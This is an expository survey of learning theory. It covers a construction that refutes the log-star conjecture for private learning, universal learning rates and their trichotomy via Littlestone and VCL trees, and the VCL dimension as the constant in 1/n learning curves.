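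*Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) constructs, for every L ≥ 4, a finite class with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L. Every private learner for this class with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs at least order L log L examples. No polynomial in the VC dimension and the logarithm of the Littlestone dimension can therefore bound the number of examples needed in general. The result also shows that Moran and Yan's L log L upper bound is tight up to a constant factor, even among classes of VC dimension 2.

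For Littlestone dimension L = 10,002 and privacy parameter δ = 10⁻⁹, their inequality gives at least 137,700 examples for error and failure probability 1/10. Without privacy, the classical bound gives 899 examples for every consistent learner, whatever L is. The log* L term in the conjecture is only 4.

### Lines on sheets of paper

Stemmer and Tsfadia start from an easy class, in which each hypothesis gives label 1 to the points on one line in the plane. Two points determine a line, so the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 2, and a private learner needs only a constant number of examples.

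A second sheet of paper shows the same line shifted upward by an unknown amount. An example on this sheet consists of a point and a claimed shift, and its label is 1 only if the point is on the shifted line and the claimed shift is correct. Suppose (1, 4) is positive on the first sheet, and (3, 11) with claimed shift 3 is positive on the second. Moving the second point down by 3 gives (3, 8), so the first line is y = 2x + 2 and the second is y = 2x + 5.

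With a longer sequence of sheets, each line is a shifted copy of the one before, and a point on sheet j comes with a list of all the shifts up to that sheet. The VC dimension stays 2. If three examples can all be positive, then positive labels on the one on the highest sheet and on one other determine the lines on all the sheets up to the highest one, and therefore the third label. The Littlestone dimension grows with the number of sheets, because the lines on the first j sheets give no information about the next shift.

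This class is still easy to learn privately, because a learner can use the list on each example to move all the points to the first sheet, learn one line there, and then use the lists to predict on every sheet.

To prevent this, the construction hides which sheets belong to the sequence. Each sheet is now named by a set of words, and the examples come from a secret chain of m = L − 2 sheets with nested names, F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ F_m. Someone who knows every sheet in the chain except one still has (m + 1)⁴ candidates for the missing sheet. The list on a sheet lets the learner move a point to any sheet inside it, but the learner doesn't know which of those sheets the whole sample shares.

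The names are chosen so that, for any three sheets, some two of them determine the smallest sheet containing all three. Two positive examples therefore still determine the label of the third, and the VC dimension remains 2. An online learner needs two mistakes to find a line, and each later mistake moves it to a strictly larger sheet, so it makes at most L mistakes in all.

Without privacy, naming a word in F_m is easy, since any word on any sheet in the sample will do. A private algorithm needs many examples to do this. Each word in F_m first appears at some level j of the chain. If we erase the examples from level j, the algorithm names a word that first appears there with probability at most 1/(m + 1)⁴, because the possible missing sheets add disjoint sets of new words. Half of the examples in the construction are blank, so each level has about n/(2m) nonblank examples. For ε = 1, restoring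 one example multiplies this probability by at most e, apart from the δ term. The chance of success at each level therefore stays small until n/(2m) is of order log m, which makes n of order m log m.

We still need to show that a good predictor would solve this word problem. Given only the names of the sheets in a sample, we can invent the lines and lists ourselves, turn each name into a labeled example, and run the learner. Each example is a point on the line with the last bit of its height hidden. The label is that bit, so a learner that doesn't know the line can only guess.

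The lines depend on secret numbers called keys, one for each sheet. A sheet's key affects only the lines on sheets that share no word with it. For every possible sheet D, we replace its key with other values, recompute the lines and lists, and check which value fits the predictor best. If the true key fits best on any sheet, we discard D.

The sheet F_m contains all the sampled sheets, so its key had no effect on the training examples, and the true value wins with probability below 1/100. If D shares no word with F_m, a different key would change the lines in a way that can't be seen in the training examples. The predictor then almost certainly fits only the true value, and we discard D. F_m survives, and every surviving sheet shares a word with it.

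This is enough to build a word in F_m. All words have the same length, and each sheet consists of the words with particular letters at certain positions. At each position, we use a letter that some surviving sheet requires there. Every surviving sheet shares a word with F_m, so none can require a different letter where F_m requires one.

The class is enormous because the number of sheets grows like a tower of exponentials in m. Stemmer and Tsfadia also built smaller classes of VC dimension 2 that need at least order log log log|H| examples, which partly answers the question about finite classes. They obtained the first versions of the constructions and proofs in long exchanges with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then simplified them.

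### Classes with the same VC and Ldim

Shortly before the refutation, Dharangutte and Sanyal compared classes with the same VC dimension and the same Littlestone dimension. They showed that the number of examples a private learner needs can differ between such classes by a polynomial factor, even at the same privacy and accuracy settings. So no formula using only these two dimensions can give that number up to logarithmic factors. Their result left open whether some formula can give it up to a polynomial.

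VC and Ldim together do not determine how many examples a learner needs under approximate privacy. The class of Stemmer and Tsfadia has VC = 2 and Ldim = L, and it needs on the order of L log L examples. A class made of 2^(L−1) thresholds and one freely labeled point has the same two dimensions but needs far fewer. A private learner can handle the thresholds with a number of examples polynomial in log* L, and a noisy majority vote settles the extra point with a few more. Private learning is possible exactly when Ldim is finite, but no known dimension gives the number of examples needed for approximate privacy.

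## How fast does the error fall when the data distribution stays fixed?

When the distribution stays fixed and the data are realizable, the best achievable error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly as the number of examples n grows. Which rate applies depends on which infinite trees the class has. The VC dimension does not determine the rate, and some classes with infinite VC dimension allow exponential decay.

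### Many learning curves under one envelope

A learning curve plots a learner's expected error on one distribution against the number of examples. For a class of VC dimension d, the lowest worst-case error a learner can guarantee after n examples is of order d/n, but the worst distribution can differ for each n. The PAC bound therefore gives the highest error that any learning curve reaches at each n, and every individual curve may fall much faster.

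The distributions from the PAC lower bound show how this happens. Let H contain all labelings of 101 points. One common point has probability 1 − w, and each of the 100 rare points has probability w/100. The learner memorizes the labels it has seen and tosses a coin for every other point. A sample of n points misses a given rare point with probability (1 − w/100)^n, and the learner then mislabels that point half the time. If we ignore the negligible chance that the sample misses the common point, the expected error is (w/2)(1 − w/100)^n.

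| Total probability of the rare points | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.0000023 | below 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.00000023 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |

The error in each row eventually falls exponentially. But the largest error in each column comes from a different row, and it falls only tenfold when n grows tenfold, as the PAC bound predicts.

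András Antos and Gábor Lugosi raised this objection to the classical lower bounds in 1996, as Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022) recount in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*. Antos and Lugosi asked which classes have a single distribution that can keep the error at order 1/n for infinitely many n.

Experiments had already given a reason to ask this question. *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1990) describes training networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units on two tasks. In the majority task, the inputs were bits, and the correct output was 1 if more than half of them were 1. In the other task, the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct output was 1 if their sum exceeded 25. For each sample size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks and tested each on 2,048 new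 examples.

With binary inputs, the error fell exponentially, and a 1/n curve fitted poorly. With real-valued inputs, a 1/n curve fitted much better than an exponential, with a squared correlation of 0.996 against 0.943. A harder pair of tasks, in which one extra bit could flip the answer, showed the same pattern, although a further test of fit did not clearly favor the exponential on the binary version. The VC dimension cannot explain the difference, because half-spaces in 50 dimensions have VC dimension 51 on both kinds of input.

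### Universal rates

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, built a general theory of such curves by changing the order of the quantifiers in the PAC guarantee. Let R be a function that falls to zero, such as 1/n. The PAC version reads:

There is a learner and a constant C such that, for every realizable distribution P and every sample size n, the expected error is at most C · R(n).

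The universal version moves the choice of constants behind the choice of distribution:

There is a learner whose expected error, for every realizable distribution P, is at most C · R(cn) for every n, where the constants C, c > 0 may depend on P but not on n.

The learner and the function R must still be the same for all distributions, and only C and c may depend on P. The constant c inside R matters for exponential rates, since e^(−n) and e^(−n/1000) differ by far more than a constant factor. A distribution counts as realizable here if H contains hypotheses of arbitrarily small error, even if none has zero error.

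The matching lower bound also uses a fixed distribution. A class H is not learnable faster than R if, for every learner, there are a realizable distribution P and constants C, c > 0 such that the learner's expected error is at least C · R(cn) for infinitely many n. R is the optimal rate of H if H is learnable at rate R but not faster.

On any domain that occurs in practice, some learner drives the error to zero on every realizable distribution, even if H contains all measurable functions. Every class is therefore learnable in the universal sense, although not every class is PAC learnable. But a class may require arbitrarily slow rates: for every R that falls to zero, however slowly, and every learner, there are a distribution and positive constants C and c for which the error exceeds C·R(cn) for infinitely many n.

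### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class with at least three hypotheses falls into exactly one of three cases:

- If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, its optimal rate is e^(−n).
- If H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, its optimal rate is 1/n.
- If H has an infinite VCL tree, it requires arbitrarily slow rates.

No class has an optimal rate such as 1/n² or 1/√n. The condition on the size of H excludes trivial cases, such as a class of two hypotheses that disagree everywhere, where one example shows which hypothesis is correct.

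An infinite Littlestone tree is a single binary tree of infinite depth in which each finite path from the root agrees with some hypothesis in H. A VCL tree combines this with shattering. Its root carries one point, each node on the next level carries two, each node on the level after that carries three, and so on. A node with k points has 2^k edges below it, one for each labeling of those points, and each finite path again agrees with some hypothesis in H. Presenting the points of each node one at a time turns an infinite VCL tree into an infinite Littlestone tree.

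A class of finite VC dimension d has no infinite VCL tree, because each node at level d + 1 would be a set of d + 1 points that the class shatters. The optimal rate for the class is therefore either 1/n or exponential, but the VC dimension does not determine which.

Dale Schuurmans had shown part of this in 1997 for chains, which are classes in which, for any two hypotheses, one gives label 1 wherever the other does. A chain allows only rates close to 1/n if it contains an infinite set of hypotheses with another member of the set between any two, and it allows exponential rates otherwise. For chains, containing such a set is equivalent to having an infinite Littlestone tree.

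### Whole numbers, real numbers and growing cubes

Suppose the points and the cut-offs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, and each hypothesis gives label 1 to every number at or above its cut-off. Binary search over the cut-offs gives Littlestone trees of every finite depth, so the class has infinite Littlestone dimension.

It has no infinite Littlestone tree, though. If the root is 1,000, for example, and its label is 1, then the cut-off is one of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a class of 1,000 thresholds allows at most nine further levels. A larger root allows more levels on that side of the tree, but never infinitely many.

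The expected error here falls exponentially with the sample size n. Suppose the learner predicts 1 from the smallest number it has seen with label 1 upwards, and 0 for the rest. Let a be the smallest number with positive probability and label 1, and let p be its probability. Once a appears in the sample, the learner's error is zero. The chance that a is missing is (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is at most (1 − p)^n. If no such a exists, the error is always zero.

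On the real line, the points with label 1 need not have a smallest member. A binary search for the cut-off never ends, and the tree of midpoints is an infinite Littlestone tree. Both classes have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension, but the optimal rate is e^(−n) on the whole numbers and 1/n on the real line.

In the third example, the domain consists of disjoint blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points. Each hypothesis labels the points in one block arbitrarily and all other points 0. The class shatters every block, so it has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable.

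Fixing the distribution and target, however, also fixes the block. A learner that predicts 1 only on points it has seen with label 1 has zero error once the sample includes every positive point that has positive probability. There are finitely many such points, so the probability that the sample misses one falls exponentially with sample size. In a tree, an edge that labels a point in block k with 1 leaves at most 2^(k−1) hypotheses, so the tree below that edge must be finite.

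| Class | VC | Ldim | Infinite Littlestone tree | Infinite VCL tree | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | ∞ | no | no | e^(−n) |
| Growing cubes (the blocks above) | ∞ | ∞ | no | no | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | ∞ | yes | no | 1/n |
| Thresholds on the real line together with growing cubes | ∞ | ∞ | yes | no | 1/n |
| All functions on the whole numbers | ∞ | ∞ | yes | yes | arbitrarily slow |

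The difference between whole and real numbers carries over to higher dimensions. Half-spaces on real vectors have an infinite Littlestone tree, but Bousquet and colleagues show that half-spaces with positive weights on vectors of whole numbers do not.

### An infinite game

The proofs for the two faster rates start from a two-player game. In each round, Player A names a point and Player B answers with a label. B wins as soon as no hypothesis in H agrees with all the labels so far, and A wins if the game goes on forever.

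An infinite Littlestone tree gives A a winning strategy. A starts with the point at the root, then follows the edge that matches each answer to find the next point. Conversely, any winning strategy for A can be written as such a tree.

If B wins, B does so after finitely many rounds. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that one of the players has a winning strategy in every game with this property. Suppose B has none. Then A can name a point for which every answer leaves B without a winning strategy. If A makes such a move in every round, the game never reaches a position in which B has won, so it never ends and A wins.

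If there is no infinite Littlestone tree, B therefore has a winning strategy, which a learner can use against an adversary. For each new point, the learner works out B's answer and predicts the opposite label. If the prediction is right, the learner forgets the point. If it is wrong, the true label was B's answer, and the learner records the point and label as the next round of the game. Infinitely many mistakes would mean that B's winning strategy never wins, so the learner makes only finitely many on any realizable sequence.

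If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, the adversary can walk down it and force a mistake in every round. A learner can guarantee finitely many mistakes on every sequence exactly when H has no such tree, and it can guarantee one fixed bound for all sequences exactly when Ldim is finite. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner predicts 0 until it sees a label 1. If the first 1 comes at 1,000, the learner can keep its total to at most ten mistakes, but the adversary could place the first 1 at a much larger number, so no fixed bound covers every sequence.

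### A Littlestone dimension beyond the whole numbers

The Gale–Stewart theorem proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't describe it. When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the Standard Optimal Algorithm is an explicit strategy. It predicts the label whose consistent hypotheses have the larger Littlestone dimension, so it can't choose between labels when both dimensions are infinite. Bousquet and colleagues extended the algorithm by using ordinals to compare infinite dimensions.

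The ordinal Littlestone dimension takes values in the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

The definition ranks finite trees by how far they can be extended, and it is recursive. An empty class has dimension −1. For any other class H without an infinite Littlestone tree, each point x splits H into the hypotheses that label x as 0 and those that label it 1, and the value at x is one more than the smaller of the two parts' dimensions. The dimension of H is the smallest ordinal at least as large as all these values.

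For thresholds on the whole numbers, choosing x = 1,000 gives 9 + 1 = 10. Larger points give larger values without limit, so the dimension is ω. If the points and cut-offs can also be negative, infinitely many cut-offs remain whichever label x gets. Each side has dimension ω, so the whole class has dimension ω + 1. In the game, ω means that A's first move fixes a limit on the number of remaining rounds. With ω + 1, A can make one move before having to fix the limit.

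The learner predicts the label with the larger ordinal. By the recursive rule, every mistake lowers the ordinal, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. When Ldim is finite, this learner is the Standard Optimal Algorithm.

When the data are random, the learner's strategy must be measurable for its probability of error to be defined, and the Gale–Stewart theorem does not guarantee this. Bousquet and colleagues proved that a measurable winning strategy exists for every class with a reasonable parametrization, a condition that almost any class used in practice meets. A key step is showing that if such a class has no infinite tree, its ordinal dimension is countable.

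### Exponential decay by batches and votes

Suppose H has no infinite Littlestone tree and the online learner runs on independent random examples. With probability one the sequence is realizable, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes. It changes its predictor only after a mistake, so at some point the predictor stops changing. A predictor with positive error would eventually make another mistake, so the final predictor has zero error.

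The probability that the predictor is still imperfect after t examples therefore tends to zero as t grows. The decrease may be very slow, because T is random and nothing limits how likely it is to be large. So feeding all n examples to one copy of the online learner does not guarantee an exponential rate.

Let t* be a batch size at which the predictor is perfect with probability at least 7/8. The algorithm splits the sample into n/t* batches, runs the online learner separately on each, and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictors. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the predictors are imperfect, but on average at most one eighth are. Since the batches are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that at least half are imperfect by e^(−0.28n/t*). With t* = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is less than one in a trillion.

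The batch size t* depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner must estimate it. It forms batches from the first half of the sample and tests the resulting predictors on the second half. It picks the smallest batch size for which fewer than a quarter of the predictors make any mistake. A batch size that usually gives imperfect predictors can pass only if their mistakes are too rare to show up in the second half. There are finitely many such sizes below t*, so the chance that any of them passes also falls exponentially.

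For classes of at least three hypotheses, an exponential rate is possible exactly when some learner's probability of having nonzero error tends to zero.

No learner can beat an exponential rate on a class of at least three hypotheses, because the sample may miss a point that distinguishes two of them. The PAC bound contains the term log(1/δ)/ε for the same reason. Any such class contains two hypotheses that agree at one point and differ at another. If each point has probability 1/2, all n examples miss the second point with probability 2^(−n), so one of the two hypotheses, taken as the target, has expected error at least 2^(−n−2) for infinitely many n.

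### A random branch of an infinite Littlestone tree

If H has an infinite Littlestone tree, an opponent trying to slow the learner down needs a single distribution that stays hard as n grows. To build one, Bousquet and colleagues choose an infinite path through the tree by tossing a fair coin at each node. The distribution gives probability 1/2 to the first point on the path, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, and each point's label is the direction the path takes from there.

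For thresholds on the real line, the path is a binary search for a random cut-off, and each label gives one more binary digit of the cut-off. After n examples, the learner has typically seen points down to a depth of about log₂ n. Deeper points have a total probability of order 1/n. If the next point is one of them, its label depends on a coin toss that none of the examples reveals, so the learner mislabels it with probability 1/2.

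With 1,000 examples, for instance, the twelfth point has probability 1/4,096, and there is a 61% chance that none of the examples is at that depth or deeper. This point alone adds about 0.5 × 0.61/4,096, or 0.000075, to the average error.

The average is over all paths, and the path that is worst for 1,000 examples need not be worst for 2,000. But the scaled error n · 2^(−k−1) from the relevant depth k is bounded by a constant, so Bousquet and colleagues can exchange the average and the limit by Fatou's lemma. Therefore, for every learner, some single path has expected error above 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

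The proof that error can fall as slowly as 1/n under a fixed distribution needs hard points at every depth along the same path. For thresholds on the whole numbers, there is a deep enough tree for each sample size n, but no single tree works for every n. These trees give PAC theory's worst-case 1/n bound, in which the distribution can change with n, but they don't give a single distribution whose error falls that slowly.

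### Forbidden patterns and the VCL game

A class with an infinite Littlestone tree has no learner that eventually stops making mistakes on every realizable sequence. But if the class has no infinite VCL tree, a learner can still rule out some patterns of labels, which is enough for its error to fall at a rate of 1/n.

In the VCL game, A names k points in round k, and B labels them. B again wins as soon as no hypothesis agrees with all the labels so far. An infinite VCL tree is a winning strategy for A, so if H has no such tree, B has a winning strategy. For thresholds, B can win by the second round by labeling the smaller of the two points 1 and the larger one 0. If the two points are the same, B gives them different labels. For a class H of VC dimension d, B can win by round d + 1 by choosing a labeling of the d + 1 points that H cannot produce.

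The learner applies this strategy to the examples. At stage k, it computes B's labeling of the points in the latest k examples. If the true labels match that labeling exactly, the learner records this as a round of the game and moves on to stage k + 1. This can happen only finitely often, because otherwise B would never win. From then on, the strategy gives every set of k points a forbidden pattern that almost surely never occurs in the data.

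The learner can then list all labelings of a sample that avoid the forbidden patterns. These labelings shatter no set of k points, so they behave like a class of VC dimension at most k − 1. The one-inclusion graph algorithm needs only this list, so it can predict the next label with expected error below k/n.

Both k and the time it takes to learn the patterns are random, so Bousquet and colleagues again use batches. The learner uses the first half of the sample to choose a batch size t and find a list of forbidden patterns for each batch. For each list, it makes a prediction by applying the one-inclusion graph to the second half, and it outputs the majority vote.

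Except with exponentially small probability, at least 9/16 of the batches have correct patterns. If the vote is wrong, at least half of all voters are wrong, so at least 1/16 of all voters are wrong despite having correct patterns. The error of the vote is therefore at most 16 times the average error of voters with correct patterns, or about 32(t* + 1)/n, plus an exponentially small term. The number t* is a batch size that gives correct patterns with probability at least 7/8. It depends on the distribution, but the 2022 paper by Bousquet and colleagues shows that for some classes the 1/n term need not depend on the distribution.

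### Arbitrarily slow learning

If a class has an infinite VCL tree, the opponent can choose how slowly the error falls. As before, a random path through the tree determines the distribution and the labels, but each level now contains a shattered set, and these sets get larger further down the path. The opponent can therefore give a level a large total probability, spread over so many points that the sample misses many of them.

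Suppose a level has a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over 100,000 points, and all deeper levels together have a probability of one in a million. Among a million examples, each point of this level appears once on average, so about 37% of the points are missing. Which deeper points appear could reveal the missing labels, but with a probability of about 37%, no example comes from a deeper level. The learner then has to guess the missing labels, so the average error is at least 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.7%.

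Deeper levels can play the same role for larger samples. Given any R that falls to zero, Bousquet and colleagues choose the probabilities of the levels and a matching sequence of sample sizes so that the expected error exceeds R(n)/40 for infinitely many n. These sample sizes may be extremely far apart, and the expected error may be much lower between them.

The growing cubes also contain shattered sets of every size, but a label 1 in one block rules out a label 1 in every other block. A single path therefore can't pass through ever larger shattered sets. By contrast, if H produces every labeling of every finite part of some infinite set, the opponent can place that set along the path. This gives the known result that the class of all functions requires arbitrarily slow rates.

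Having an infinite VCL tree is a weaker requirement than shattering an infinite set. For example, take an infinite VCL tree whose points are all different, and let those points be the domain. Let each hypothesis follow the labels along one infinite path and give label 0 to every point off it. Any shattered set of two or more points then lies inside a single node, so no infinite set is shattered, but the class still requires arbitrarily slow rates.

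### What the constants leave open

Universal rates don't bound the error at any particular sample size, because C and c can depend on the distribution. In the whole-number example, the error after n examples is at most (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of the smallest positive number that can occur. If p is one in a billion, this bound stays close to 1 for millions of examples. The learner also can't reliably estimate p from the examples, because n examples never rule out a smaller positive number with probability far below 1/n.

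Bousquet and colleagues reply that practitioners measure learning curves on a fixed data source, training on samples of increasing size and plotting the test error. To observe the PAC rate, they would have to repeat this for many distributions and keep only the worst result at each size. This is a good reason to study the shape of individual curves, but it does not help someone who has 10,000 examples and wants to know in advance what error to expect. The 2022 paper says that its results do not describe learning curves at any finite sample size.

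That paper also narrows the gap by splitting the error bound, for many classes, into a 1/n term whose size depends only on H and a term C · e^(−cn), which is the only part that depends on the distribution. Equivalently, each distribution has a "kick-in time" after which a bound of the PAC form holds. This time may be arbitrarily long, and the learner does not know it.

The two kinds of guarantee are most useful together. The whole-number learner above errs on a new point only if that point is smaller than every positive number in the sample. Among n + 1 random points, the chance that the last is positive and smaller than every other positive number is at most 1/(n + 1). The learner's expected error is therefore at most 1/(n + 1) under any distribution, which gives it a PAC guarantee too. If p = 0.0001, this bound is smaller than the exponential one up to about 117,000 examples and larger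 after that.

A learner cannot always achieve both the best universal rate and the best worst-case rate. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies regression with squared error. For a finite list of M predictors, ERM has an exponential universal rate, but its worst-case excess error can be of order √(log M/n), while the optimum is log M/n. Several methods that average the predictors over time reach the optimal worst-case rate but lose the exponential one. Q-aggregation, which weights the predictors by a rule that rewards disagreement among them, achieves both. For countably infinite lists, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that a learner must trade one guarantee against the other.

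### Learning curves of neural networks

The trichotomy appears to fit Cohn and Tesauro's experiments. Half-spaces on 50 bits form a finite class, so their optimal rate is exponential, while half-spaces on real vectors have an infinite Littlestone tree and an optimal rate of 1/n.

The theorem does not explain the exponential curves that Cohn and Tesauro measured. A half-space can differ from the majority rule on only one of the 2^50 possible inputs, so the smallest positive error is about 10⁻¹⁵. The standard bound for finite classes, the number of half-spaces times (1 − 2^(−50))^n, drops below 1 only after about 10¹⁸ examples, and the experiments stopped at 500. On the real-valued task, the lower bound of 1/n applies to a distribution chosen to be hard for the learner, whereas Cohn and Tesauro drew their inputs uniformly.

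Other theories of the time predicted exponential learning curves if there was a gap between perfect networks and the next best ones training could produce. The journal version of *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (Cohn and Tesauro, 1992) found no evidence of such a gap in the tasks with exponential curves.

This difficulty is much greater for large networks. A network with W weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32W) functions, so every fixed architecture gives a finite class, and its optimal universal rate is exponential whatever the task. With a billion weights, the finite-class bound requires about 2.2 trillion examples to guarantee an error of 1%, so the exponential rate has no bearing on the sample sizes that developers use.

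Measured curves also look different. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss of language models falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text, with an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the text reduces the loss by about 7%. Several assumptions of the trichotomy fail in this setting. The next word is not a fixed function of the preceding text, so the data are not realizable. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy data, where the same trees separate the infinite classes but the rates are slower. There are also far more than two labels, a case that *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, 2023) covers. Developers usually enlarge the network as the data grow, so H changes along the curve, and they train by gradient descent instead of voting over batches.

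The theory explains how a network can learn one task much faster than its VC dimension suggests. The VC bound limits only the worst-case error over all distributions at each sample size, so the error on a single distribution can fall faster. The theory does not explain why the error falls with a particular exponent. If a class has an infinite VCL tree, its error may fall like n^(−0.1) on one distribution and much faster or much more slowly on others.

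## What does the VCL dimension measure?

The VCL dimension of a class measures how large the 1/n term in its learning curve must be when the distribution stays fixed as the sample size n grows. The trichotomy of rates groups together all classes with optimal rate 1/n, whether their best error is close to 1/n or to 1,000/n, and the VCL dimension distinguishes between these cases. It is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller.

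### Lower bounds for a single distribution

Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, looked for lower bounds whose hard distribution stays the same as n grows, unlike that of the PAC bound. In a strong minimax lower bound of d′/n, every learner has a fixed distribution and target for which its expected error is at least d′/n for infinitely many n. They asked how large d′ can be for each class. For a finite class, the largest d′ is 0, because some learner's expected error falls exponentially for every distribution and target. A finite class can have any finite VC dimension, so d′ can be 0 however large the VC dimension is.

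The main positive example consists of k separate copies of the interval from 0 to 1. Each hypothesis sets a separate cut-off on each copy, so the VC dimension is k. If the points are uniformly distributed, then for every learner some choice of cut-offs keeps the error above (1 − η)k/(2n) for infinitely many n, however small η > 0 is. The one-inclusion learner has error at most k/(n + 1), so this lower bound is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

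To prove it, Antos and Lugosi choose the cut-offs at random. A new point lands between two neighboring sample points on its copy. If the cut-off also lies between those neighbors, the learner can't tell from the sample which side of the new point it is on. Even the best guess is therefore wrong with probability at least the distance from the new point to the nearer neighbor, which averages about k/(2n).

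A lower bound on the average error over random targets does not by itself show that any single target is hard. Suppose each hypothesis gives label 1 to a single whole number, and the target is number i with probability proportional to 1/(i log² i). The average error of any learner is then at least of order n^(−5/2), yet some learner's error falls exponentially for every target. In the example with k copies, at most 2k of the n + 1 points are neighbors of a cut-off, so the errors counted in the proof have probability at most 2k/(n + 1) for every target. This bound is about four times their average probability, and it lets Fatou's lemma give a single target that is hard for infinitely many n.

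The bound carries over to any class that behaves like k independent thresholds along k separate curves. This gives k = 2d for boxes in d dimensions, d + 1 for balls, d for half-spaces, and md for neural networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of m threshold units. Antos and Lugosi suggested using the largest such k as a dimension, but it is zero for some classes whose error cannot fall faster than 1/n. Thresholds on the rational numbers are an example, because they have an infinite Littlestone tree but a countable set contains no curve.

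### Trees with k points at every node

Bousquet and colleagues answered the general question in 2022 using infinite trees in which every node has k points and 2^k edges below it, one for each labeling of those points. Every finite path must agree with some hypothesis in H. The VCL dimension of H is the largest k for which H has such a tree. It is 0 if H has no such tree for k = 1, and infinite if H has such trees for arbitrarily large k.

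For k = 1 the tree is an infinite Littlestone tree, so the VCL dimension is 0 exactly when the class has no such tree. At least for classes of three or more hypotheses, this is also exactly when the optimal rate is exponential. The VCL dimension is at most the VC dimension because every node is a shattered set.

The VCL trees used to characterize arbitrarily slow rates have 1, 2, 3, … points per node on successive levels. For every k, starting an infinite VCL tree at level k and keeping only k points in each node gives a k-point tree. A class with an infinite VCL tree therefore has infinite VCL dimension.

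The converse fails, because a class can have infinite VCL dimension without having an infinite tree whose nodes keep growing. For each k, take a group of k lines. Each hypothesis picks one group, sets a cut-off on each line in that group, and labels all other groups 0. The k-th group has an infinite tree with k points per node, so the VCL dimension is infinite. But if a point at the root is labelled 1, only the hypotheses that picked that point's group remain. These have finite VC dimension, so the nodes below can't keep growing.

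### The two parts of a learning curve

Let d be the VCL dimension of H, and suppose it is finite. Bousquet and colleagues proved two bounds:

- Some learner has, for every realizable distribution, constants C, c > 0 such that its expected error is at most 8d/n + C · e^(−cn) for every n.
- If d is at least 1, there is one distribution over the points such that, for every learner, some realizable labeling keeps the expected error at or above d/(100n) for infinitely many n.

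The largest d′ in Antos and Lugosi's question therefore lies between d/100 and 8d. The linear term depends only on H, while C and c may also depend on the distribution. If d is infinite but H has no infinite VCL tree, the rate is still 1/n, but no single constant holds for all distributions. For every learner and every number a, some distribution keeps the error above a/n for infinitely many n. In the class with groups of lines, the group that the target uses determines the constant.

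For example, the class that combines thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 with every labeling of 100 extra points has VC dimension 101 but VCL dimension 1. Thresholds never shatter two points, so every node of a tree with two points per node would need an extra point. No point can appear twice on a path, so the tree would end after 100 levels.

Suppose half of the probability is uniform on the interval and the other half is spread evenly over the extra points. The learner puts its cut-off midway between the closest points with different labels, memorizes the extra points it has seen and tosses a coin for the others. Its expected error is about

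1/(2n) + ¼ · (1 − 1/200)^n.

| Examples | Error on the interval | Error on the extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻²² |

The interval becomes the larger source of error after about 1,300 examples. If the extra points had a total probability of 0.1% instead of 50%, the interval would permanently become the larger source only after about 650,000 examples. The term 1/(2n) would stay the same, because the interval would receive more examples but its errors would also count for more.

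### Why the linear term does not depend on the distribution

In the 2020 paper, the learner for 1/n rates finds forbidden patterns for sets of k points. The number k is random, can depend on the distribution, and appears in the error bound. In the 2022 version, Player A names d + 1 points in every round. Since H has no infinite tree with d + 1 points at every node, Player B still has a winning strategy, and every forbidden pattern covers d + 1 points.

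The one-inclusion graph then predicts with error at most d/(n + 1). Only the time it takes to find the patterns depends on the distribution. The learner handles this unknown time with the same batches and majority vote as before, which adds the exponential term to the error bound.

The factor 8 comes from the vote. Usually more than 5/8 of the batches have correct patterns, so if half of the voters are wrong, at least 1/8 of all voters are wrong even though their batches have correct patterns. The written proof does not account for the one-inclusion step using only half the sample, and correcting this alone would double the constant to 16. The theorem still holds, because giving that step more of the sample and requiring more batches to be correct brings the constant below 8.

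When d is at least 1, the exponential form of the other term matters little. For each distribution, C · e^(−cn) eventually falls below d/n, so for large enough n the term can be dropped if the constant 8 is raised to 9. Bousquet and colleagues point out that a doubly exponential term would also work. The exponential term matters most when d = 0, because it is then the whole bound.

This learner is very different from ERM. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) analyzes ERM in a similar way, but with single branches instead of whole trees.

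### A hard distribution that does not depend on the learner

The 2020 proof of the 1/n lower bound puts all the probability on one random path of a Littlestone tree. A learner that knew which points can occur would know the path, and therefore the labels. The 2022 proof instead spreads the probability over every node of the tree and uses a hidden random path to determine the labels.

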